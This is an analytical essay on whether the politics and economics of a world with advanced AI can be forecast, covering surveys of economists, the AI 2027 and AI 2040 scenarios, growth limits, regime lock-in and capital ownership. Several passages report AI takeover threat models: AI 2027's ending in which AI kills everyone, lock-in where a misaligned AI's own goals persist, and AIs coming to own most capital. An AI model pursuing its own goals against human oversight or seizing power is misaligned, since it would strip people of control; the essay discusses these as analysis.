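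Governments have a better chance of deciding who has the strongest AI than rulers had of keeping the printing press from their enemies, which could make the politics of AI easier to foresee. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, while any skilled metalworker could build a press.

### One power or many?

If wide distribution makes politics hard to predict, politics might be easier to predict if one government or company controlled the strongest AI, but only for someone who knows what that government or company wants.

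If 100 governments each had a 50% chance of sharing the profits from AI with their citizens, and decided independently, the number that shared them would very probably be between 40 and 60. If one government decided for the whole world, either everyone would get a share or nobody would. Concentrating power this way makes the outcome harder to predict until the ruler's wishes are known, and much easier afterwards. But governments copy one another, so 100 real decisions would be less predictable than those in this example.

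The dominant actor's aims can also depend on small events. After the Cold War the United States was by far the strongest military power, but few people in 1995 predicted that it would invade Iraq in 2003. The president who ordered the invasion had won the decisive state of Florida by 537 votes. In Switzerland, by contrast, power is widely spread, but politics is easier to predict than in many dictatorships because the parties follow settled rules. The same four parties have shared the government for most of the time since 1959. Distributing superhuman AI widely is therefore most dangerous where no rules bind the people who get it.

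RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes one scenario, "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China, and another, "The New '90s", in which centralised development strengthens the United States. But having AGI might not be enough to dominate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail.

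Carvalho thinks much depends on how expensive the best AI is to build and run. If it stays expensive, a few companies in the United States and China could absorb a large part of the world economy and threaten to cut off countries that displeased them. If it becomes cheap, every country could run its own and the threat would lose its force. Even then, the companies that build products on top of AI might dominate, as Google and Amazon did on the internet. Governments could also restrict AI for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competition. Carvalho's worry about citizens losing bargaining power applies in both cases, since cheap AI would replace workers just as well.

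In 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote a specific scenario for distributed AI, in which the world is divided by the 2040s into police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments. Some of the earlier steps can already be compared with events. The foundation expected the American government to respond slowly, and by mid-2026 an argument inside the White House had stalled federal AI policy, The Next Web reports. It also expected the largest models of around 2030 to be easy to control, which now looks doubtful.

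### Will the strongest AI be widely available?

The argument assumes that companies will sell superhuman AI to everyone. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

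The companies had already limited access in several ways that year. In April, Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had better safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, it disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unnamed "Model 2", which it described as a routine experimental model and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but at first reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

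Holding a model back delays the spread of its abilities but may not stop it, since Chinese companies have usually been only months behind and some of them publish models that anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes how developers can no longer withdraw access to a model or add safeguards after publishing it. Even without a model to copy, rivals would probably catch up eventually.

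The most likely outcome is probably that many people would have AI that was superhuman by today's standards, while a few companies and governments had better AI. A forecaster would then have to predict both how all those people would interact and what those companies and governments would want.

Keeping a model private would not protect workers either. A company could sell finished legal work or software without letting customers use the model that produced it. Mills mentions a similar possibility, in which the strongest AI stays inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products. Fewer people could then use it to plan an attack, but its effect on jobs and tax revenue could be almost the same as if the model were public. People might also trust the companies less if they knew about the strongest models only from leaks.

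### What new technology leaves in place

Technology has changed greatly since 1800, but many features of politics have not. Britain is still an island, Russia still has long land borders that are hard to defend, and the United States still has an ocean on either side. Governments still worry most about powerful neighbours. Someone who believes that interests, geography and institutions outlast inventions can point to Tetlock's forecasters, whose forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders beat a base rate even 25 years ahead.

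This is a good reply to the argument from speed. Faster research doesn't change where mountains and oceans are, and a constitution that takes years to amend will probably look much the same next year. It also helps answer part of the argument about rivals. If Fearon is right, a country with a far larger economy still could not safely invade a nuclear power, so some borders should survive even a very large lead in AI. Geography protects much less against small groups with biological weapons, since a disease can cross an ocean in a day.

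Public reaction may even favour continuity, because unions, courts and voters have often slowed new technology. American ports, for example, have automated more slowly than the machines allowed.

The reply is weakest against the concern that governments may no longer depend on their citizens. A government's interests come partly from what it needs, and if it stops needing educated workers and willing soldiers, those interests will change even if its geography doesn't. Institutions might survive anyway, out of habit or because politicians still compete for votes. The United States has held every presidential election on schedule since 1792, including one during the Civil War. But throughout that time, presidents needed the cooperation of a very large number of people to govern.

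## What do forecasters say when asked to look past advanced AI anyway?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, asked several hundred people to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey also asked for forecasts for a world in which AI had overtaken people at most kinds of work. It took about eight hours on average to complete.

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers had hoped to recruit famous economists, such as Nobel prize winners, but only two of the 69 were in that group. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for economists who ignored the invitation because they found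 the subject silly.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
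| Rapid | Outdoes every freelance engineer | Finishes years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so forecasters had to judge how quickly businesses would use it. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%.

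### An economy with precedents

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid | Superforecasters, rapid | Public, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
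| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists expect large changes in the rapid scenario, but most of them have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population and other trends.

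Ordinary households would gain much less than the economy as a whole. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the median household's income to rise 24% after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, while the economy more than doubles.

If the median economist's growth forecast is right, no country will outgrow the rest of the world this century in the way Davidson describes. Suppose rapid AI raised American growth from 2.5% to 3.5% while everyone else stayed at 2.5%. The United States would need about 110 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

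The economists were very unsure of these figures. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7% a year. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and in about ten at 7%. In the economists' pooled answers, there was roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers, so the pooled ranges understate those forecasts.

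The economists most often justified their modest forecasts by pointing out that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. This argument is good for 2030 but weaker for 2050, twenty years after the abilities in the rapid scenario arrive. Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces after they became invaluable for most jobs. Yet the economists expect about 20% of the labour force to have white-collar jobs in 2050, almost the same as today, even if AI outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers by 2030. Slow adoption alone probably could not produce that result, though laws that protect jobs or customers who prefer to deal with people could.

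Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If *Y* is the outcome and *S* is the scenario, then

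Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. The researchers then split each term into individual economists' own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists.

| Source of the variance | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
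| Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

By this measure, about 98% of the economists' disagreement over growth in 2030 concerns the effects of AI, and 2% concerns how fast AI will improve. But disagreement accounts for a small part of the total variance, most of which comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

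A rough calculation shows why disagreement about AI progress explains so little of the disagreement about growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The economists think the rapid scenario would add about one percentage point to growth, so increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. By comparison, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario spanned 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

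If the economists had expected rapid AI to add 20 percentage points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have moved their forecasts by almost three points. So the result applies to a group that mostly expects AI to have modest effects, and it can't explain why they disagree with people who expect the economy to double every year. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views.

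The method probably also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so two economists who disagreed only about which of those was more likely would seem to disagree about AI's effects. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so forecasts for 2050 could differ because one economist expects AI to hardly improve after 2030 and another expects superintelligence by 2040. Both problems make the 39.7% in the table hard to interpret.

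### How the scenarios look in December 2026

By December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is about what the slow scenario describes for 2030. AI has also solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so its progress in mathematics already resembles the rapid scenario. Robots are much further behind. None can help in an arbitrary home, and driverless taxis run only in some cities, whereas in the moderate scenario they can drive anywhere a person can.

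The condition about cost and reliability makes the comparison less clear. An agent that usually finishes a day's programming but sometimes breaks something without noticing is not yet as reliable as a good freelancer. One brilliant proof from an expensive run doesn't meet the condition either, unless AI can do such work routinely at a reasonable price. Even so, AI has four more years to improve before the scenarios' deadline, and the 39% chance that the economists gave slow progress now looks too high.

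That might not change their economic forecasts much. Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists had, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

### The questions nobody asked

The survey did not cover which country would lead, which companies would own the AI, or whether the United States would still be a democracy in 2050. A forecast that the richest tenth will hold 80% of the wealth doesn't identify who will be in that tenth.

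The researchers chose to study the American economy, and nothing suggests they left these questions out because nobody could answer them. They could have asked for America's share of world output in 2050 under each scenario, and someone could eventually have scored the answers. Tetlock and his co-authors on the 25-year study had suggested that people might be able to forecast countries' economic rankings. The participants did forecast some political events. For example, the median economist gave Congress a less than 1% chance of adopting a universal basic income by the end of 2026.

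Karger and colleagues report that some participants who expected the fastest growth raised doubts of their own about whether American GDP would still mean much, since nobody knows whether a factory in space would count towards it. Others in this group thought the United States might no longer exist. A forecaster who believes that can still give a growth rate, but it leaves out most of what they expect.

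Other groups have focused on who leads. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five scenarios around two variables, whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor dominates, and gives each scenario two endings. These ten endings help show what could happen, but they would be a forecast only if someone estimated how likely each one is.

### Two endings for one story

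People writing a story have to say who does what, so they can't leave out politics as easily as survey designers can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that *AI 2027* was one of his "best attempts at actually guessing what's going to happen".

His team notes in the scenario that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are better grounded than the later ones. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then in the story, an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The team thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before this point but would consider extreme measures afterwards.

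The team has run more than 30 four-hour exercises that start from that moment, with 8 to 14 people playing the governments and companies. Most end with superintelligence. All have included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war. In some, the governments do very little and the leading company ends up with the power. So players who begin in the same position reach very different political outcomes. The results are not probabilities, because the organisers chose the starting point and many players probably shared their assumptions. But they fit the view that the technology is easier to foresee than how governments will respond to it.

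*AI 2027* has two endings. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and arrived at one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone. To show a more hopeful possibility, it then wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, in which the company slows down and a small committee of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence. Power ends up with very few people or none, depending on a decision that a handful of people make under pressure.

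The scenario has two endings, but its writers didn't necessarily think them equally likely. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as it describes.

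### A plan with a growth rate

AI Futures Project calls its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, let each other inspect their data centres, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, that the scenario assumes the American government does what the team recommends. Other countries act in their own interests. The writers give this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) account of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

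*AI 2040* is therefore best read as a conditional forecast that assumes the political decisions and works out their economic consequences. Output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. A payment to every citizen starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Over the 2030s the world economy grows about 200-fold, an average of 70% a year.

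The scenario also addresses economic dominance. Alexander calculates that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. (Each year multiplies the ratio by 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25, and 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3.) In the story, the two countries prevent this by agreeing to confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. The scenario therefore doesn't predict what would happen without such a deal.

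Kokotajlo is much less specific about politics in the 2030s. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he called the social effects "hard to predict" but expected existing political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt". He did not indicate what the new factions would want. He expected society to change more slowly than technology because people would still think at their usual speed, though AI advisers would speed them up somewhat.

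In a comment on the team's announcement, one reader objected that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, although the government has legal powers that might allow this. This is a good objection, because a government that believed superintelligence was coming would have an obvious reason to want control of it, and a takeover would lead to a very different distribution of power.

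### Could output really grow 200-fold?

The economic commentator James Pethokoukis finds the economics of *AI 2040* weak even if its claims about technology are accepted. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he argues that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to dismiss a whole scenario. That standard is too strict, because a scenario can get its growth rate badly wrong and still be right that two rivals would want to inspect each other's data centres.

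Harford (2025) raises a better objection in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* He points out that as farming, manufacturing and computing became vastly more productive, people spent more of their money on things that had not, such as health care, education and restaurant meals. Farming is now about 1% of the American economy, so if its productivity doubled and people ate no more than before, only about half a percent of the country's resources would be freed for other uses.

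Economists call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a model of weak links by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti implies that AI will make output only about 4% higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might become visible some time after 2100.

A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and people must still do a share *s* of the work. Even if machines did everything else instantly and every worker moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If people still had to do 10% of the work, output could rise at most tenfold. For it to rise 200-fold, people could be needed for at most 0.5% of the work. Real economies are more flexible, since customers can switch to whatever becomes cheap,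 but the example shows how few human bottlenecks there can be in *AI 2040*.

Very fast growth would be much more plausible if machines could do everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could build more of itself. With no other improvement in technology, the economy could double in about a year, or in about two years if people consumed a fair part of the output. *AI 2040* has growth of 85% a year, which means doubling in about 13 and a half months. To grow that fast while also making everyone rich, almost all output would have to go into building more machines, or technology would have to be better than today's. It is reasonable to expect better technology from billions of AI researchers, but reaching that speed by 2033 leaves little time for setbacks.

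### Where forecasters stop, and why

Kokotajlo meant to continue his first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), to AGI and beyond, but he writes that he "chickened out" and ended it in 2026. His loss of nerve is weak evidence about the future. He might have learned something useful about his own judgment if he had gone on and been wrong.

Governments often end their forecasts at 2030 because of how they plan to use them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), leaves out any new policy because officials will use the scenarios to test policies. That suits the purpose, but it also leaves out the government reactions that make later years hard to foresee. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also stops at that year, with four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down.

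Matt Clancy, the sceptic in Asterisk's debate, has a stronger reason. Growth of 20% a year for ten years would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and he doubts that economists' growth models still work so far outside the conditions they were built to describe. If he is right, the 85% in *AI 2040* deserves little trust. But his doubt applies equally to a confident forecast that growth will stay near 3%, because that forecast also requires a model of an economy nobody has seen.

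In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI will take over half of knowledge work less than three years after it arrives, and a 50% chance that it will do so in less than ten. He declines to give the number of years for 75%, because by then other changes would have made the idea of "diffusion" obsolete. An economist in 1800 would have had similar trouble forecasting how many horses London would need in 2000. But Alexander does give odds for whether life in 2100 will look like utopia, because that question will still make sense whatever the economy looks like.

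### Different evidence or different histories?

In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho saw "no sign of convergence" in the debate over AI and growth. One explanation is that the two sides look at different evidence about AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years, with the economist Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, which would make an economy about five times as large after ten years.

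Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's estimate is for AI that can profitably do a small share of today's tasks, while Korinek's highest figure is for machines that can do nearly all of them. Better evidence about what AI can do should bring such forecasts closer together, and AI Frontiers recommends watching which jobs AI automates.

The other explanation is that people disagree about how technology changes history. The economists in the survey compared AI with electricity and the personal computer, which spread slowly and left growth near its usual rate. Kokotajlo compares it with the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions, which changed people's religions and politics as well as their incomes. Someone who thinks of AI as the next computer, rather than the next Industrial Revolution, will expect growth of 3% even from a very good AI.

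The survey mostly supports this second explanation. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability, 61% and 62%, that AI progress would be moderate or rapid. But when both groups assumed rapid progress, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in 2050 and the economists expected 3.5%. The February panel also supports it, since a higher chance of rapid AI made little difference to its economic forecasts. Different views of history can't explain everything, though, because people disagreed more within each group than the two groups disagreed with each other.

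Recent events have also given each side some reason to keep its view. AI's abilities improved faster than almost everyone predicted, but output and employment hardly changed.

The speed of adoption may be the best early test of the economists' view. They forecast that generative AI would assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. Todd reports that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. If the two measures are comparable, growth at that pace would take the share past 10% well before the end of 2030. That would weaken the argument that AI will spread slowly, but people could still be the weak link in the tasks AI can't do.

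## Are some distant outcomes easier to foresee than the years in between?

Someone who drops a ball into a bowl soon loses track of it as it rolls from side to side, but still knows that it will end up at the bottom. Unlike errors in a weather forecast, errors in predicting the ball's position shrink with time. Suppose the ball starts 10 cm from the centre, and friction halves the width of its swing every five seconds. After five seconds, the forecaster knows only that the ball is within 5 cm of the centre, but after 35 seconds it is within a millimetre.

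*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) gives the example of a traveller whose location after one hour may be very hard to predict, but who will have arrived after five. Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history, makes a similar point about chaotic systems. Their exact path soon becomes unpredictable, but they stay within a limited set of states, called an attractor. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day in 2050, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

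Bostrom also conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology allows, whichever they develop first. A forecaster could then predict that a capability will exist without knowing who will get it first or what they will do with it. Those are serious gaps in a forecast of wealth and power, so the forecaster also needs to know which other features of the far future behave like the ball. The main candidates are physical limits, competition, regimes that AI makes permanent, and the ownership of capital.

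### Limits on energy

Energy use can't grow by a steady percentage for very long. If it grows at rate *r*, it reaches a given limit after

*t* = *k*/*r*

years, where *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The table applies their formula to all energy use.

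| Limit | Multiple of present use | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat that would boil water at the Earth's surface | 11,000 | 310 | 62 |
| The sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,020 | 200 |

The Earth would become uninhabitable well before water boiled. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, a planet like ours would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy.

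The size of the limit hardly affects these dates. If ten times as much sunlight were available, the first limit would be reached 77 years later at 3% growth and 15 years later at 15%. The growth rate matters much more, and 15% is a doubtful figure for all energy because it is roughly how fast AI's electricity use has grown, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Still, the limits rule some forecasts out. If energy use rose in step with the 85% annual growth in *AI 2040*, in under 15 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growth that fast must be brief, unless the economy needs less and less energy for each dollar of output or moves into space. Even in space, the speed of light limits growth. A civilisation whose energy use grew by 3% a year would have to expand faster than light once it had filled a sphere 100 light-years in radius.

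Physical limits only narrow the range of outcomes. A war or a long stagnation could keep energy use far below those limits, and knowing them doesn't help predict which country or company will control the energy.

### Competition for room to grow

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) tries to describe our descendants a million years from now. He accepts that new inventions make it hard to foresee even the next few doublings of the economy. He avoids this problem by assuming that, in a million years, technology will have almost stopped improving and will be available to nearly everyone.

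His other main assumptions are that:

- nothing travels faster than light, and no aliens interfere
- useful resources are concentrated in scattered places, such as stars
- travel between them is possible but costly, so settlers can usually repel invaders
- settlers behave in different ways and pass their behaviour on to their descendants
- nobody coordinates them.

Under these conditions, whoever expands fastest ends up at the frontier. If one group of settlers advances at 10% of the speed of light and another at 10.1%, the second will be 500 light-years ahead after half a million years, and the first will find the best stars taken. Hanson concludes that life at the frontier would be hard, because settlers who put many resources into luxuries or into looking after the places they settled would fall behind.

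Hanson is modest about this surprisingly specific forecast, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Life far behind the frontier would depend on how the first settlers to stay there behaved, which he thinks may be arbitrary. The prediction could also fail if a strong central government kept all settlers alike.

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) makes a broader prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that what they want is more descendants. Governments that controlled reproduction would not necessarily prevent this, because evolution would then favour whoever was best at winning government support. He thinks the only escape is for a civilisation-wide government to stop evolution almost completely, which he fears would lead to slow decay. He later added that many stable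 outcomes might be possible.

One reader objected that most creatures might want to multiply while a few that wanted territory held most of the resources. This is a good objection to predictions about wealth, because the most numerous group need not be the richest.

Farming is an example of competition producing a lasting result that few people would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. An observer who understood this could have predicted that farming would spread, but not which peoples would gain the most land or what they would believe.

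Assadi thinks three things could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or weapons and defences that let each community safely ignore its rivals. If each had a 50% chance of arising when the others had not, the chance of getting none would be 12.5%. For that to fall below 1%, each would need a chance of about 78%. Assadi doesn't offer probabilities, but the argument is a fair reason not to dismiss Hanson's prediction.

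Selection also takes time. As Hanson notes in *Long Views Are Competitive*, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is less likely to last for decades. Assadi points out that technology now changes so quickly that a practice can stop being useful before competition has had time to spread it. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for example, although this probably makes them less competitive. So competition may be a poor guide to the turbulent years after superhuman AI but a better guide to a later period when technology has stabilized.

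### Regimes that could last

If a regime never changed, much of the future would be easy to predict once it was in place. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make very long-lasting regimes possible. Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something different, people rebelled or foreigners invaded. AI systems don't grow old, and a government could store exact copies of the systems that enforced its rules, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. It could also use AI instead of soldiers and officials who might rebel.

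Keeping copies protects very well against random errors. Suppose an error has a 1% chance of changing a stored instruction each year. If the government keeps five copies and follows the majority, the yearly chance of losing the instruction falls to about one in 100,000, as long as errors affect each copy independently. Copying doesn't help if the original instruction was wrong, because all five copies will contain the same mistake.

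To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could last that long, and perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military power supported it at the start and it could defend itself. It would also need AI that reliably pursued the goals people had given it, because otherwise the AI's own goals might be the ones that lasted.

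They argue that such a regime is possible, not that anyone will create one. But even a small chance could add up over time. If the chance of somebody establishing a permanent regime were 2% each decade, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years would be 87%. A forecaster could then be fairly confident of lock-in without knowing who would rule or what they would want. The 2% is only an illustration, and the result also depends on the regime being permanent. If regimes sometimes collapsed, the future might instead consist of one long-lived regime after another.

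### Owners of capital

As in Davidson's account of today's economy, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so if the rich keep buying machines, their returns fall and wages rise. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this has kept capital accumulation from increasing inequality without limit. If machines could do all the work, this would no longer limit inequality. Capital owners, who have historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, would eventually receive nearly all of it.

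Income inequality would then settle at a very high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest national figure they know of is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If some people persistently saved more than others, inequality would keep rising.

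Suppose Ana and Ben each own $1 million, earn 10% a year on it and have no wages. Ana saves 90% of her income and Ben saves 70%, so Ana's wealth grows by 9% a year and Ben's by 7%. After *t* years, Ana is

(1.09/1.07)^*t*

times as rich as Ben. The table compares this with two taxes. One takes half of their capital income, and the government spends it on something that doesn't add to their wealth. The other takes 2% of their wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally between them, and they invest what they get back.

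| Years | Ana's wealth, no tax (Ben = 1) | Income tax | Shared wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 41 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The income tax slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. With the shared wealth tax, Ana's lead levels off at about 2.25. If a government seized nine-tenths of Ana's untaxed fortune in year 100, she would be 36% poorer than Ben and would need about 24 years to catch up. If the law stopped protecting property, or an AI took everything they owned, their saving habits would no longer matter.

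Without taxes, Ben in this example has about $870 million after a century, so the forecast is about relative wealth. But people who start with no capital have nothing to earn a return on. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a milder case, in which people still work. Automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled people with little wealth consume less than they would have without it.

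#### Can governments tax the owners?

Trammell and Patel think democracies might find it easier to redistribute income after full automation, because they would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Capital would also be easier to move because robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers.

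They therefore favour a global tax on capital, but a tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Whether the savers pull ahead depends mostly on whether governments can agree on a tax and enforce it.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) supports part of the forecast. In its model, AI software needs chips and robots to run on. Once AI can do all essential work, software is plentiful and hardware is scarce, so the owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income. If people still have to do some essential tasks, workers keep a substantial share. Taxing capital to fund payments to everyone, or distributing shares in it equally, would greatly reduce income inequality. But the model keeps inequality in capital ownership fixed at its starting level, so it provides no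 separate evidence that savers will own a growing share of capital.

The owners of AI software eventually receive almost nothing in this model, though they may do very well for a time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes instead that they keep receiving about an eighth of output. In a country that imports its AI, foreigners then end up owning about 70% of the capital. A domestic wealth tax can greatly reduce inequality among residents, but it doesn't reach the foreign owners. So even if capital replaces labour as the source of income, economists can still disagree about whether the gains will go to companies that own AI models or those that own chips and robots.

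#### What the critics dispute

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. The distinction is useful because machines could take over all work even if there were other ways to limit inequality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people in such debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of those assumptions are false.

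The most important of them may be that present owners will keep their property. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sees a contradiction in expecting AI to become all-powerful while property law stays the same. Both could happen if AI reliably obeyed the law, but that is a large assumption. Thompson also expects people to find new work that others value, as they did when farming needed fewer workers. This second argument is less convincing, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Under full automation, workers would have to rely on customers who preferred a human.

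Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in a comment on the essay that AIs would probably end up owning the capital themselves, because they would know better than human investors which new assets were valuable. Growiec and colleagues consider a similar case, in which AIs own a growing stock of capital. Inequality among humans might even fall, but humans would own a shrinking share of the economy.

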